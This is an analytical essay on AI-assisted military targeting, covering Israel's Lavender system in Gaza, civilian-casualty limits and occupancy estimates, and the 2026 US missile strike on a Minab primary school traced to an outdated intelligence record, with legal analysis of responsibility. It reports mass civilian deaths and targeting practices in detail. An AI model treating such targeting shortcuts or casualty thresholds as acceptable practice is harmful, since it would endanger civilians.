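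B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, any of whom would pass a check for a male voice. Delay also causes errors. In November 2023, according to Kingsley, seven hours passed between the last check on a money changer's whereabouts and the strike meant for him. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women.

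A 20-second check of a target's sex therefore does not address legal qualification, removes only women at classification, and cannot distinguish one man from another at identification. Whether the law required more depends on what was feasible, which Wolf explains as what is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. A slower review has a military disadvantage because each analyst clears fewer targets.

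The Post's staffing figure allows a rough estimate of the time available to check each target. About 300 soldiers ran the target centre around the clock. If a third of them were on duty at any time, they had 2,400 working hours a day. The army attacked about 430 targets a day in the first five weeks, which leaves more than five hours for each. The actual time was much shorter, because many of the soldiers had other tasks and many recommendations never led to a strike, but it would have to be a thousand times shorter to fall to 20 seconds. Commanders preparing a ground invasion had reason to hurry, since each militant they missed might soon be shooting at their troops. A junior suspect asleep at home was less urgent, and he would probably have been there again another night.

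Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak go further than Wolf. In a September 2026 interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, they discuss their analysis of Lavender, in which they concluded that the system violates international humanitarian law. If the reports are accurate, that is a strong conclusion about how some units used it. A score that only suggested where analysts should start looking would be easier to defend. One of the Post's sources described this practice: "you start with Lavender, and then you do the intelligence work". The source complained that soldiers sometimes skipped the intelligence work entirely.

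### When the right man is at home

Even a perfectly accurate target list would not have removed the larger danger to civilians, which came from where and when the army attacked. Officers who spoke to +972 said that the army bombed suspected militants in their homes as a first option, usually at night, because it was easier to find them there. A night attack spares the pupils in the example of a depot beside a school, but it endangers the whole family when the target is a home.

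One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the air force bombed 1,000 houses with eleven people in each, killed everyone inside, and had mistaken a civilian for a militant in one house in ten, it would kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians. Perfect identification would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 1,100 civilians, but the other 9,000 would still have died. The legality of the other 900 strikes would depend on proportionality and on whether the attacker could have hit the militants somewhere else or in some other way.

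The case of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, shows how much the second question can matter. According to Kingsley, before the air force bombed his home in 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning. Everybody escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 a jet bombed the house he was visiting without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The Times judged from a fragment that the weapon was a guided one-ton bomb. Israel has confirmed that it was targeting a member of Islamic Jihad, so the deaths were not caused by misidentification or poor aim. The 2014 warnings had also let al-Najjar escape, which an attacker can use as a reason not to give them. Even if circumstances excuse the lack of a warning, the harm to the family still counts.

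Three officers told +972 that the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, which are cheaper and often destroy the whole building. One explained that nobody wanted to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. But under the principle of proportionality, an attacker may accept less harm to a target's neighbours when the target is less important, because the strike brings a smaller military advantage.

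### How many civilian deaths officers could accept

+972's sources disagreed on whether the army would accept up to 15 or up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Kingsley's evidence for the higher figure is stronger, because the Times reviewed military records and checked the orders with officers who knew their content. The Times traced the rules over the first months of the war.

| Period | Rule on expected civilian deaths |
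|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | often zero, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | up to 20 in each strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October | up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| 10 October | no daily limit |
| 5 November | special permission above 10 for junior militants who posed no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | special permission for nearly all strikes above 10, except on the most senior commanders |

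US officers typically had a threshold of zero for a low-ranking Islamic State commander. Israeli generals or political leaders occasionally approved endangering more than 100 civilians in a strike on a senior Hamas commander. An Israeli officer also needed a senior commander's approval to strike a target too close to a school or health facility, but Kingsley reports that senior commanders regularly gave it.

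A senior officer told the Times that the military changed its rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The military says that it examines each target individually and does not attack if the expected harm is excessive. It also argues that Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians limit which precautions are feasible. The officers who spoke to +972 agreed that Hamas operated under hospitals and schools, but said that the army attacked many junior suspects in houses where there was no military activity. They also said that the army applied the same limit to every junior suspect, without separately weighing what his death would achieve. If so, officers were applying a fixed limit even though the law requires them to judge each attack individually.

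The level of the threshold still mattered. B. remembered it falling to five for a period, a change that does not appear in Kingsley's account. B. complained that this made attacks very difficult, because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. His complaint is good evidence that a low limit saves lives.

### Counting people by their phones

A limit on expected deaths protects people only if officers know how many people are present. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a simple model to estimate this. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers then assumed that the same share of residents had left every building in a sector. According to the Post, one program showed a green light if the estimated occupancy was 25 per cent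 or less, and a commander could then consider bombing.

The Malaka family's house in Gaza City had 16 residents before the war. At 25 per cent occupancy, the model would have estimated four people inside. When the air force struck the house on 16 November 2023, in what the military said was an attack on a tunnel, 52 people were there because dozens of relatives had taken refuge. Two surviving brothers told the Times that at least 42 people died. An estimate of four would have met even the limit of five, but the number of people inside was far above 20.

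The error was predictable because some houses empty and others fill up when people flee, so a neighbourhood average doesn't show which buildings are crowded and where a strike would kill the most people. Young children have no phones, and many adults had no electricity to charge theirs. Human Rights Watch found data for the same 620 areas, apparently published online by the military by accident, whose population figures matched a ten-year-old census. US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023. The soldier who described the green light said that phoning residents would have been more accurate but would have taken far longer.

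### What the estimates were for

Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, in their documentary *‘NAZA’*. The film was released in September 2026, and its title is the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. It is only partly new evidence, because some of the testimony had already appeared in +972's reports. One officer said that in hundreds of cases he cleared a strike knowing that a family was going about its normal life in the house. Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally rather than merely accepting their deaths.

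The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* objects that estimating how many people a strike will kill does not prove that anyone wanted to kill them, since commanders must make such estimates to obey the rule of proportionality. A cyber intelligence expert interviewed for the article gave the example of software that compares directions of attack to keep a neighbouring building out of the blast. The military, quoted by Kampmark (2026) in *The language of extermination*, accused the film of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of its procedures.

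The objection is right about the calculation itself, which officers can use either to avoid deaths or to authorise them. But an officer who expected ten civilians to die cannot later describe their deaths as an accident. The Jerusalem Post accepts that the real dispute is over the limits and the reliability of the estimates, and Kingsley's findings are damaging on both points. One question in the genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice is whether Israeli leaders also intended to destroy Palestinians as a group. Israel says it complies with international law.

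Another problem, raised in Ben Daniel's essay, is that the law applies to each attack separately, so lawyers can approve thousands of strikes without anyone judging the total harm. A thousand strikes, each expected to kill 20 civilians, would be expected to kill 20,000. The limit of 500 a day was a crude attempt to cap the total, and an American law professor told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Israeli officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 the month before. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and nobody has established how many people died in strikes on targets that software had proposed.

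The military is better placed than anyone else to investigate how often Lavender was wrong. It might find out by comparing Lavender's lists with what it knows about the people it killed. It has confirmed that the Military Intelligence Directorate database used in an investigation described by Common Dreams exists, though it disputed the published figures. But eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. It announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in Gaza only in August 2026 (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). They concern the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics, not the air force's target lists.

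## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Within a week, a US military assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, and officials soon traced the mistake to an outdated intelligence record. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

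### From naval building to school

The school building used to belong to the base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to some time between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times (2026) gives a wider range for the separation, 2013 to 2016. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened there.

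The change of use was visible in satellite images. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared and that the school had three public entrances. A sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been painted blue and pink. The play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school had its own website, and Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, found archived copies that placed the school next to the IRGC compound. According to Air Force Times, it was also active on social media.

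The school had links to the IRGC, but these did not make the building a military objective. An Associated Press reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name, set up for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others were local children from Iran's Baluch minority.

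In May the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The Associated Press found that the school and the base shared an outer wall. But US rules require a separate protected record even for a school inside a base, so the location helps explain how the mistake began but not why it lasted ten years.

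The compound also contained a civilian medical clinic. New walls went up around the building in 2022, according to The Washington Post, which could not establish whether the attack hurt anyone there.

### The record and the coordinates

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each target has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school building's entry.

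According to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the DIA's code for the building still marked it as a military target when the agency passed the data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. Many people should have checked the information, and the investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

The Washington Post's sources disagreed about what planners thought the building was. One said planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the missile had missed the depot or planners had mistaken the school for it. The preliminary findings point to mistaken identity rather than a missed shot, because the school building itself had been mislabeled.

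The record probably survived so long because few people had a reason to look at it. For years the DIA gave more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, according to The New York Times. When the navy became a leading target of the war, planners had to rely on records that analysts had neglected. Tenet had described the same weakness after the Belgrade bombing.

The building may have been on a target list long before anyone used AI to plan the campaign. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if the site had not been among them. Planners added hundreds of other locations in the last few weeks before the attack. Three people familiar with the vetting process said the older targets may not have been checked again.

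A three-star commander usually gives the final approval after legal advisers have reviewed the target. Nobody has said publicly who approved this target or what its file contained.

### The morning of 28 February

The strike took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., staff at the school decided to send the children home and phoned parents to ask them to come. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

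The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10:45, an hour into the war, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But a father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told The Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door for his two sons when the missile struck. Both boys died. Karyanipak spoke in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties, and the governor is not an independent witness either. On either account, the strike came within about two hours of the start of the war, so planners had almost certainly chosen the target in advance.

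The missile was probably a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile. A video verified by The New York Times shows one hitting the naval base beside the school that day, and Just Security reports that experts who examined images of missile fragments found them consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The video does not show the missile that hit the school, so the case for American responsibility also depends on the pattern of damage, the timing and the military's own inquiry. Israel has denied any role in the strike, though it is unclear whether Israeli intelligence helped planners choose the target.

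Because a Tomahawk has no crew, the last good opportunity to notice the playground in Minab came before launch. In the Kunduz and Kabul strikes, people were watching the target when they fired and still misunderstood what they saw.

The number of missiles that hit the school is also unknown. Karyanipak heard one explosion, then two more after five or ten seconds, and thought there might have been a fourth. A video shows at least four plumes of smoke. The Associated Press counted at least five damaged buildings across the compound but could not determine how many weapons had struck the school.

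### How many people died

| Who counted | Deaths reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, by the end of the day | at least 108 bodies | Associated Press |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Ali and Stewart |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, within days | 168 | Associated Press |
| Iranian officials, in May | more than 175 | Stewart and Zengerle |
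| Iranian state media, in a later report | 168 children and 14 adults | CNN |

Airwars has the best-supported count, because it identified 157 of the dead by name. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured. The doctors warned that their early figure was probably too low.

CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that 168 children were killed, but this is probably a misreading of the total death toll. The Jerusalem Post, citing Iranian officials, gives 168 as the total, including about 110 children. Iran has used the number for propaganda. Its football team wore it on badges at the World Cup, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". Iran has not published a list of names. Still, 168 is the upper end of Airwars'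 independent range, and nobody outside the Iranian government has confirmed the higher totals.

### An investigation without a published result

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. According to CNN, analysts completed the first two within a week. In the third, the DIA usually studies all available images and other intelligence to explain what happened. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July.

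Instead, the Pentagon assigned a separate investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April, according to a CNN article republished in Egypt Independent. Central Command then kept it for further review. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Another source told CNN that the military could have done both.

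The DIA may have been left out for political reasons. Its earlier analysis of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undermined President Trump's account of how well they had worked, and the administration later dismissed the agency's director. CNN's sources did not establish that this affected the Minab inquiry.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said he had not read it and added, "I don't think it was us." In 2021, the Pentagon admitted its mistake less than a month after the Kabul strike. A UN fact-finding group has opened its own investigation, according to Middle East Eye.

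Without the report, the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the story than for others. Satellite images, videos and the school's website establish that the building was a school, that a wall separated it from the base and that both were struck on the same morning. The physical evidence also points strongly to the United States as the attacker. The public knows about the DIA's label, the coordinates and the missed checks only from officials who spoke anonymously. Several news organisations heard similar accounts from these officials, but they may have been describing the same briefing. It is still unknown who approved the target, when anyone last reviewed the record and whether software proposed the building.

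### The checks that could have stopped the strike

A recent photograph was the most obvious safeguard. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An analyst who used such an image to check what the building was would have had a good chance of recognising a school. The sports field alone might not have been enough, since military bases have them too, but coloured walls and three entrances from the street would have been harder to explain on a base.

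Someone may well have looked at a recent image without asking that question, since the analysts who estimate collateral damage normally take the target's identity from others. An online search for the address might have worked better, because the school's website would have directly contradicted the label.

A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had found the mistake and identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not reach enough of the staffs and agencies involved. The people who developed the targets did not know about it. The Decoder, summarising a report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the finding as a note that the military missed. As with the Chinese embassy's address in Belgrade, the government had information that could have prevented the strike, but it was not in the sources the planners consulted.

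Officials also had more general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's reporting that analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. A warning that many records are old gives a commander a reason to postpone strikes on buildings that nobody has rechecked, even if it doesn't identify which record is wrong, especially since buildings cannot move.

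A stronger office for civilian protection might also have helped. Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that Hegseth's staff cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, and that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. A former official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality", but that explanation is too simple, because the record had probably been wrong since about 2016 and the office existed for more than a year before the cuts without correcting it. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to look for such errors, just before a war in which their work would have mattered.

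Software could have given a warning without advanced AI. A program could flag every target that was last verified long before the planned strike, and check each target against public maps. There is no public evidence that the US system ran either check on the school, or that it gave a warning that people ignored.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The Washington Post reported that the total had reached 5,500 by 11 March, about 460 a day. Israel had struck another 3,400. Airwars found that the two countries hit more sites in the opening days than at the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign, including Gaza.

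The figure of 86 seconds measures how fast the missiles and bombs arrived, not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Teams can work on many files at once, and planners prepared most of the first day's targets beforehand. The Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. If that meant 9,000 hours spread across all 8,900 targets struck by 11 March, each target would have received about an hour. This estimate is rough because the phrase is vague and planners must have found some of the targets after the war began.

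An average review time can also hide targets that got no review. Half the targets might get two hours of attention each while the rest get none because their files look complete. An old record with a clear label and precise coordinates may get less scrutiny than a new one with obvious gaps. The number of targets probably meant that nobody reviewed the school building's identity, even briefly.

Suppose a plan for the first day of a war includes 1,000 buildings with old records, and analysts can recheck 40 a day. If they have 15 days, 400 buildings will still be unchecked when the war is due to begin. The commander can delay the war, find more analysts, attack the 400 buildings anyway, or leave them until analysts have had another ten days.

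After the first strikes, an enemy will move weapons and people out of known sites, so a commander may want to destroy as much as possible before that happens. This is a good reason to strike missile launchers and aircraft immediately, but a weaker one for a building that planners thought was a factory or a depot, since machinery and large stocks of munitions take time to move.

Officials have said that staff struggled with the volume of data. Many DIA analysts work at Central Command, but a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the amount may have overwhelmed them. The newspaper reported in March that the United States was sending more analysts to vet targets. If analysts could not vet targets quickly enough, producing targets faster would have lengthened the backlog.

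### Human error or software error

Many people suspected from the start that AI had played a part in the strike. Albergotti says this was partly because the strike came soon after reports that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and during the company's public dispute with the Pentagon. On 12 March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether the Maven platform had identified the school as a target.

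Officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at AI models and other data-processing software, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They blamed a common kind of human mistake. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, Maven's main supplier, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

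The case that the mistake began with human error is strong. People let the record go out of date and failed to pass on the analyst's discovery. The Belgrade bombing shows that an agency can pick the wrong building by hand, using three maps. If the school had been on a target list for years, planners might have attacked it even without Maven.

But even if Maven copied the wrong label accurately, it may have helped to spread the error. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare likewise cites senior officials who said that the platform identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. If it did this for the school, it made an old entry look like a current recommendation. A commander who saw the building in a ranked list, with coordinates and a suggested weapon, might reasonably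 have assumed that someone had checked it recently.

Critics also point to the speed of the planning. Two people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that combining it with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. If planners could have prepared only 200 targets for the first day, they might have left out a minor building at the edge of a naval base, or had time to check it. By November, according to Newsweek, press reports based on US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told The Washington Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data had always been the hardest part.

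Lawfare argues that whether AI was involved is the wrong question and blames the Defense Department's own conduct. This is a useful correction, because people decided how many targets to strike and how much checking to require. But the software is still relevant, because they made those decisions with a tool that let them strike far more targets.

Palantir and its critics may therefore both be right, because the software could have worked as designed and still made the strike more likely. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by releasing the system's logs. The logs should record whether Maven proposed the building or displayed an existing target, whether its ranking moved the building into the first wave, and what the reviewers saw about the age of the record. If planners put the school on the first day's list by hand, before Maven processed it, that would largely rule out the software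 as a cause. "Human error" would be an incomplete explanation if Maven's ranking put the school there.

### Rechecking old targets

By March the United States was sending in more analysts, which deals with part of the failure. The analysts can clear the backlog if commanders hold back targets that haven't been checked, but they will achieve less if the target list grows as fast as the staff.

Central Command has been less open about what it learned. CNN's sources said it "locked down" the interviews with service members who took part in the strike and let only a handful of officers see the details. An investigation needs some secrecy to protect witnesses, but US forces were still bombing Iran, and a short description of the mistake, without names, could have helped the officers choosing targets.

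Some targeting specialists want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon later moved in this direction with a programme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Meanwhile, the DIA has been slow to replace its old target database. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson said only that the agency's analysts did thorough work.

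A check of this kind fits the failure in Minab well, because information about the school was online. Its false alarms are also less harmful than those of software that looks for targets, which may lead to deaths if it wrongly marks a civilian building as military. An analyst only loses some time when a checking program wrongly marks a military building as civilian.

Suppose a database lists 10,000 military buildings, of which 100 have become civilian. A program correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, or 495. Analysts would have to check 585 buildings. At half an hour each, that is about 293 hours of work, which eight people could finish in a 40-hour week. These numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be many times worse before the work became impractical for a force that plans its strikes months ahead.

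The check would still miss ten civilian buildings, probably those with little or no presence online, such as a village clinic. It must also use information from outside the target database, or it will only confirm the old label. An enemy could mark a missile store as a school on a public map, so a conflict between sources should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal from the target list.

An analyst had recognised the school in Minab years before the strike, but the building stayed on the target list. An automatic flag for such a conflict could be just as ineffective if it only added another note to a file. The flag would have to block the target until a named person had looked at the building and recorded what it was.

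## Who is legally responsible for the Minab strike

A log of who checked a building, and when, would also help establish who is legally responsible for a mistaken strike on it. No such log from Minab is public, so lawyers have had to argue from press reports, satellite images and a UN inquiry. An attack can break the law of war without being a war crime, and a state can owe compensation even if no court could convict anyone. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers the question of a breach separately, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, published the next day, considers American accountability.

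### Whether the strike broke the law of war

In Just Security's analysis of the strike, Joseph Orenstein reads the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets as objective, so aiming at a school breached it whatever the attackers believed. Under the US reading, attackers comply if they reasonably believe in good faith that the target is military. The two readings lead to different results only if the planners' mistake was reasonable, which depends on what information counts as available to them.

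On a narrow reading, only the information in the target's file counts. A broader reading also counts anything the attackers could have found with modest effort, such as the school's website. The Pentagon's manual, as quoted in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), refers to information "available to them at the time", which favours the narrower reading. But the manual also lists fresh images and rechecks among the feasible precautions, which would make little sense if the file were always enough.

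Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the naval compound. The Iranian Foreign Ministry argues that the school was therefore a target in its own right and that the attack clearly violated the principle of distinction. Under the US reading, the strike's accuracy does not settle that question, because a precise hit is good evidence that planners wanted to destroy the building, but not of what they thought it was.

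Critics have a stronger case on the duty to verify, because they can make it under either reading. Orenstein points out that the target was a fixed site in an area that US intelligence could observe, and that the school was visible in unclassified satellite images. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, adds that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands take the rule to require accurate intelligence on protected sites before an attack. The duty also grows with rank, because a senior commander can order new satellite coverage of a coastline and a junior officer cannot.

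Under the manual, poor military judgement is not by itself a failure to take precautions. That rule would excuse one officer's mistake more easily than a failure by everyone involved to recheck the compound. Kumar reports that satellite images also show a clear impact on the roof of the medical clinic there. If planners aimed at the clinic too, they had failed to identify two protected sites, one inside the compound and one next to it. The Pentagon could argue that its staff rechecked as many targets as time allowed and that waiting would have led to deaths, but it has published no such defence. On 2 April more than 100 international law experts based in the United States concluded that the strike probably broke the law of war. The public evidence supports a failure to verify the target more strongly than any other breach.

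UN investigators quoted by YAC News, a campaigning news site, found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart (*UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab*, 2026). The second killed many children who had moved to the upper floor. Orenstein asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. Someone may have had a chance to stop the attack if several minutes passed, but not if the gap was five or ten seconds, as one father remembered. In that case, the mistake was to send several missiles at a building without checking it. Launch records and the missiles' flight data should show how long the gap was.

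### The state of mind that a war crime requires

A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. A court must also find that a particular person acted with a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about the degree of fault required.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. Article 30 requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and knows of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that somebody who took part in the attack knew the building was civilian.

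| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Someone knew the building was a school and chose to attack it | War crime |
| Recklessness | Someone knew of a serious risk that it was civilian and attacked without checking | War crime in the view of many lawyers, but probably not under the Rome Statute |
| Negligence | Nobody thought of the risk, though a careful officer would have | Not a war crime, but possibly an offence under US military law |

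Orenstein thinks a war-crime case is unlikely to succeed. Nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known the building was a school, and an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of intent. The US War Crimes Act does not help a prosecutor much, because it covers murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

Kumar argues that recklessness can be enough for criminal liability. In its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross defines "wilfully" to mean intentionally or recklessly. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese wrote in 1999 that a court may convict someone who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians. In the Galić case in 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully.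 The US military generally reads "willfully" to mean deliberately, but Kumar notes that this reading would not protect anyone from prosecution under international law.

These precedents support the legal rule, but their facts differ from those of the Minab strike. A gunner shelling a town knows that civilians live there and risks hitting them. The planners of the Minab strike may have believed that there were no civilians in the building. In the Galić case, the judges also required prosecutors to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. By analogy, a court might ask whether a reasonable planner could have taken the school for a military building. A reasonable planner could have made that mistake after reading only the file, but probably not after studying a recent photograph.

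The case for recklessness therefore depends on who received which warning. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from an Iranian state broadcaster, relays a CNN report that senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. A warning on the school's own record would be powerful evidence against anyone who saw it and went ahead, while a general notice that many records were old would be weaker evidence. According to the Associated Press, an analyst had identified the school years earlier, but the people who developed the targets reportedly did not know. Both reports appeared after Orenstein wrote in March 2026, and they weaken his premise that nobody had been alerted, though they do not refute his view.

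A general warning might still count heavily against a senior commander. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 400 buildings with old, unchecked records, knowing that about one such record in 100 is wrong. Each building has a 1 per cent chance of being civilian, which a court might not call a serious risk. But across all 400, the commander should expect to hit four civilian buildings, and the chance of hitting at least one is about 98 per cent. The commander takes this larger risk by deciding how many unchecked buildings to attack, whereas an officer who clears a single target takes only the 1 per cent risk. Criminal charges usually focus on one attack, so a court is likely to look only at the decision to strike the school and miss the larger risk.

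Marta Bo, a researcher on military technology, goes further than Kumar in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo agrees that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo writes that the failure here was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it is hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk.

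This inference is reasonable if one person had all the information. It is weaker if several people each handled one part and assumed that somebody else had checked the rest, because even an obvious mistake can then go unnoticed. The experts who signed the April statement concluded more cautiously that the strike could be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

### What the UN mission found

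The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reproduces this finding from paragraph 126 of the report.

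The mission studied satellite images, videos and weapon remains, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters. According to YAC News, the mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, quotes the mission's view that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than simple negligence, but it had no access to the people who made the decision. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission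 acknowledges in paragraph 126 that its evidence does not include American answers or the Pentagon's findings. It also attributed awareness of the risk to a country, whereas a criminal court would need to find that an individual had that state of mind.

Ynetnews reports that, according to the mission, US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with American officials' account of an outdated building label. If the mission is right, planners had a recent reason to study the building, and their failure to notice the school is harder to excuse.

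Some lawyers with no wish to defend the strike found the mission's reasoning inadequate. The Opinio Juris article describes the US-Israeli attack on Iran as an act of aggression and expresses no doubt that both countries committed war crimes in the conflict, but it calls the mission's analysis unconvincing. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

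One difficulty is that the mission classified the strike as an indiscriminate attack. The standard example of that crime is rocket fire scattered over a town without being aimed at a particular military objective. At Minab, by the mission's account, US forces aimed at one building. That looks more like a direct attack on a civilian object, which under the Rome Statute would require knowledge that the object was civilian. The mission's classification is defensible if an attacker who has not checked what a building is is not aiming at a military objective. But the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the finding rests on customary law.

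The finding has political weight, but "reasonable grounds" is a far lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could normally hear a case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the matter.

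### What the United States owes as a state

The United States is easier to hold responsible than any individual, because a state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do. A claimant would have to prove that US forces fired the missile and broke international law, but would not have to identify which officer was at fault.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. According to Shalev, the head of US Central Command said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with a US missile. But Airwars noted that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. A claimant would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have consented in some form.

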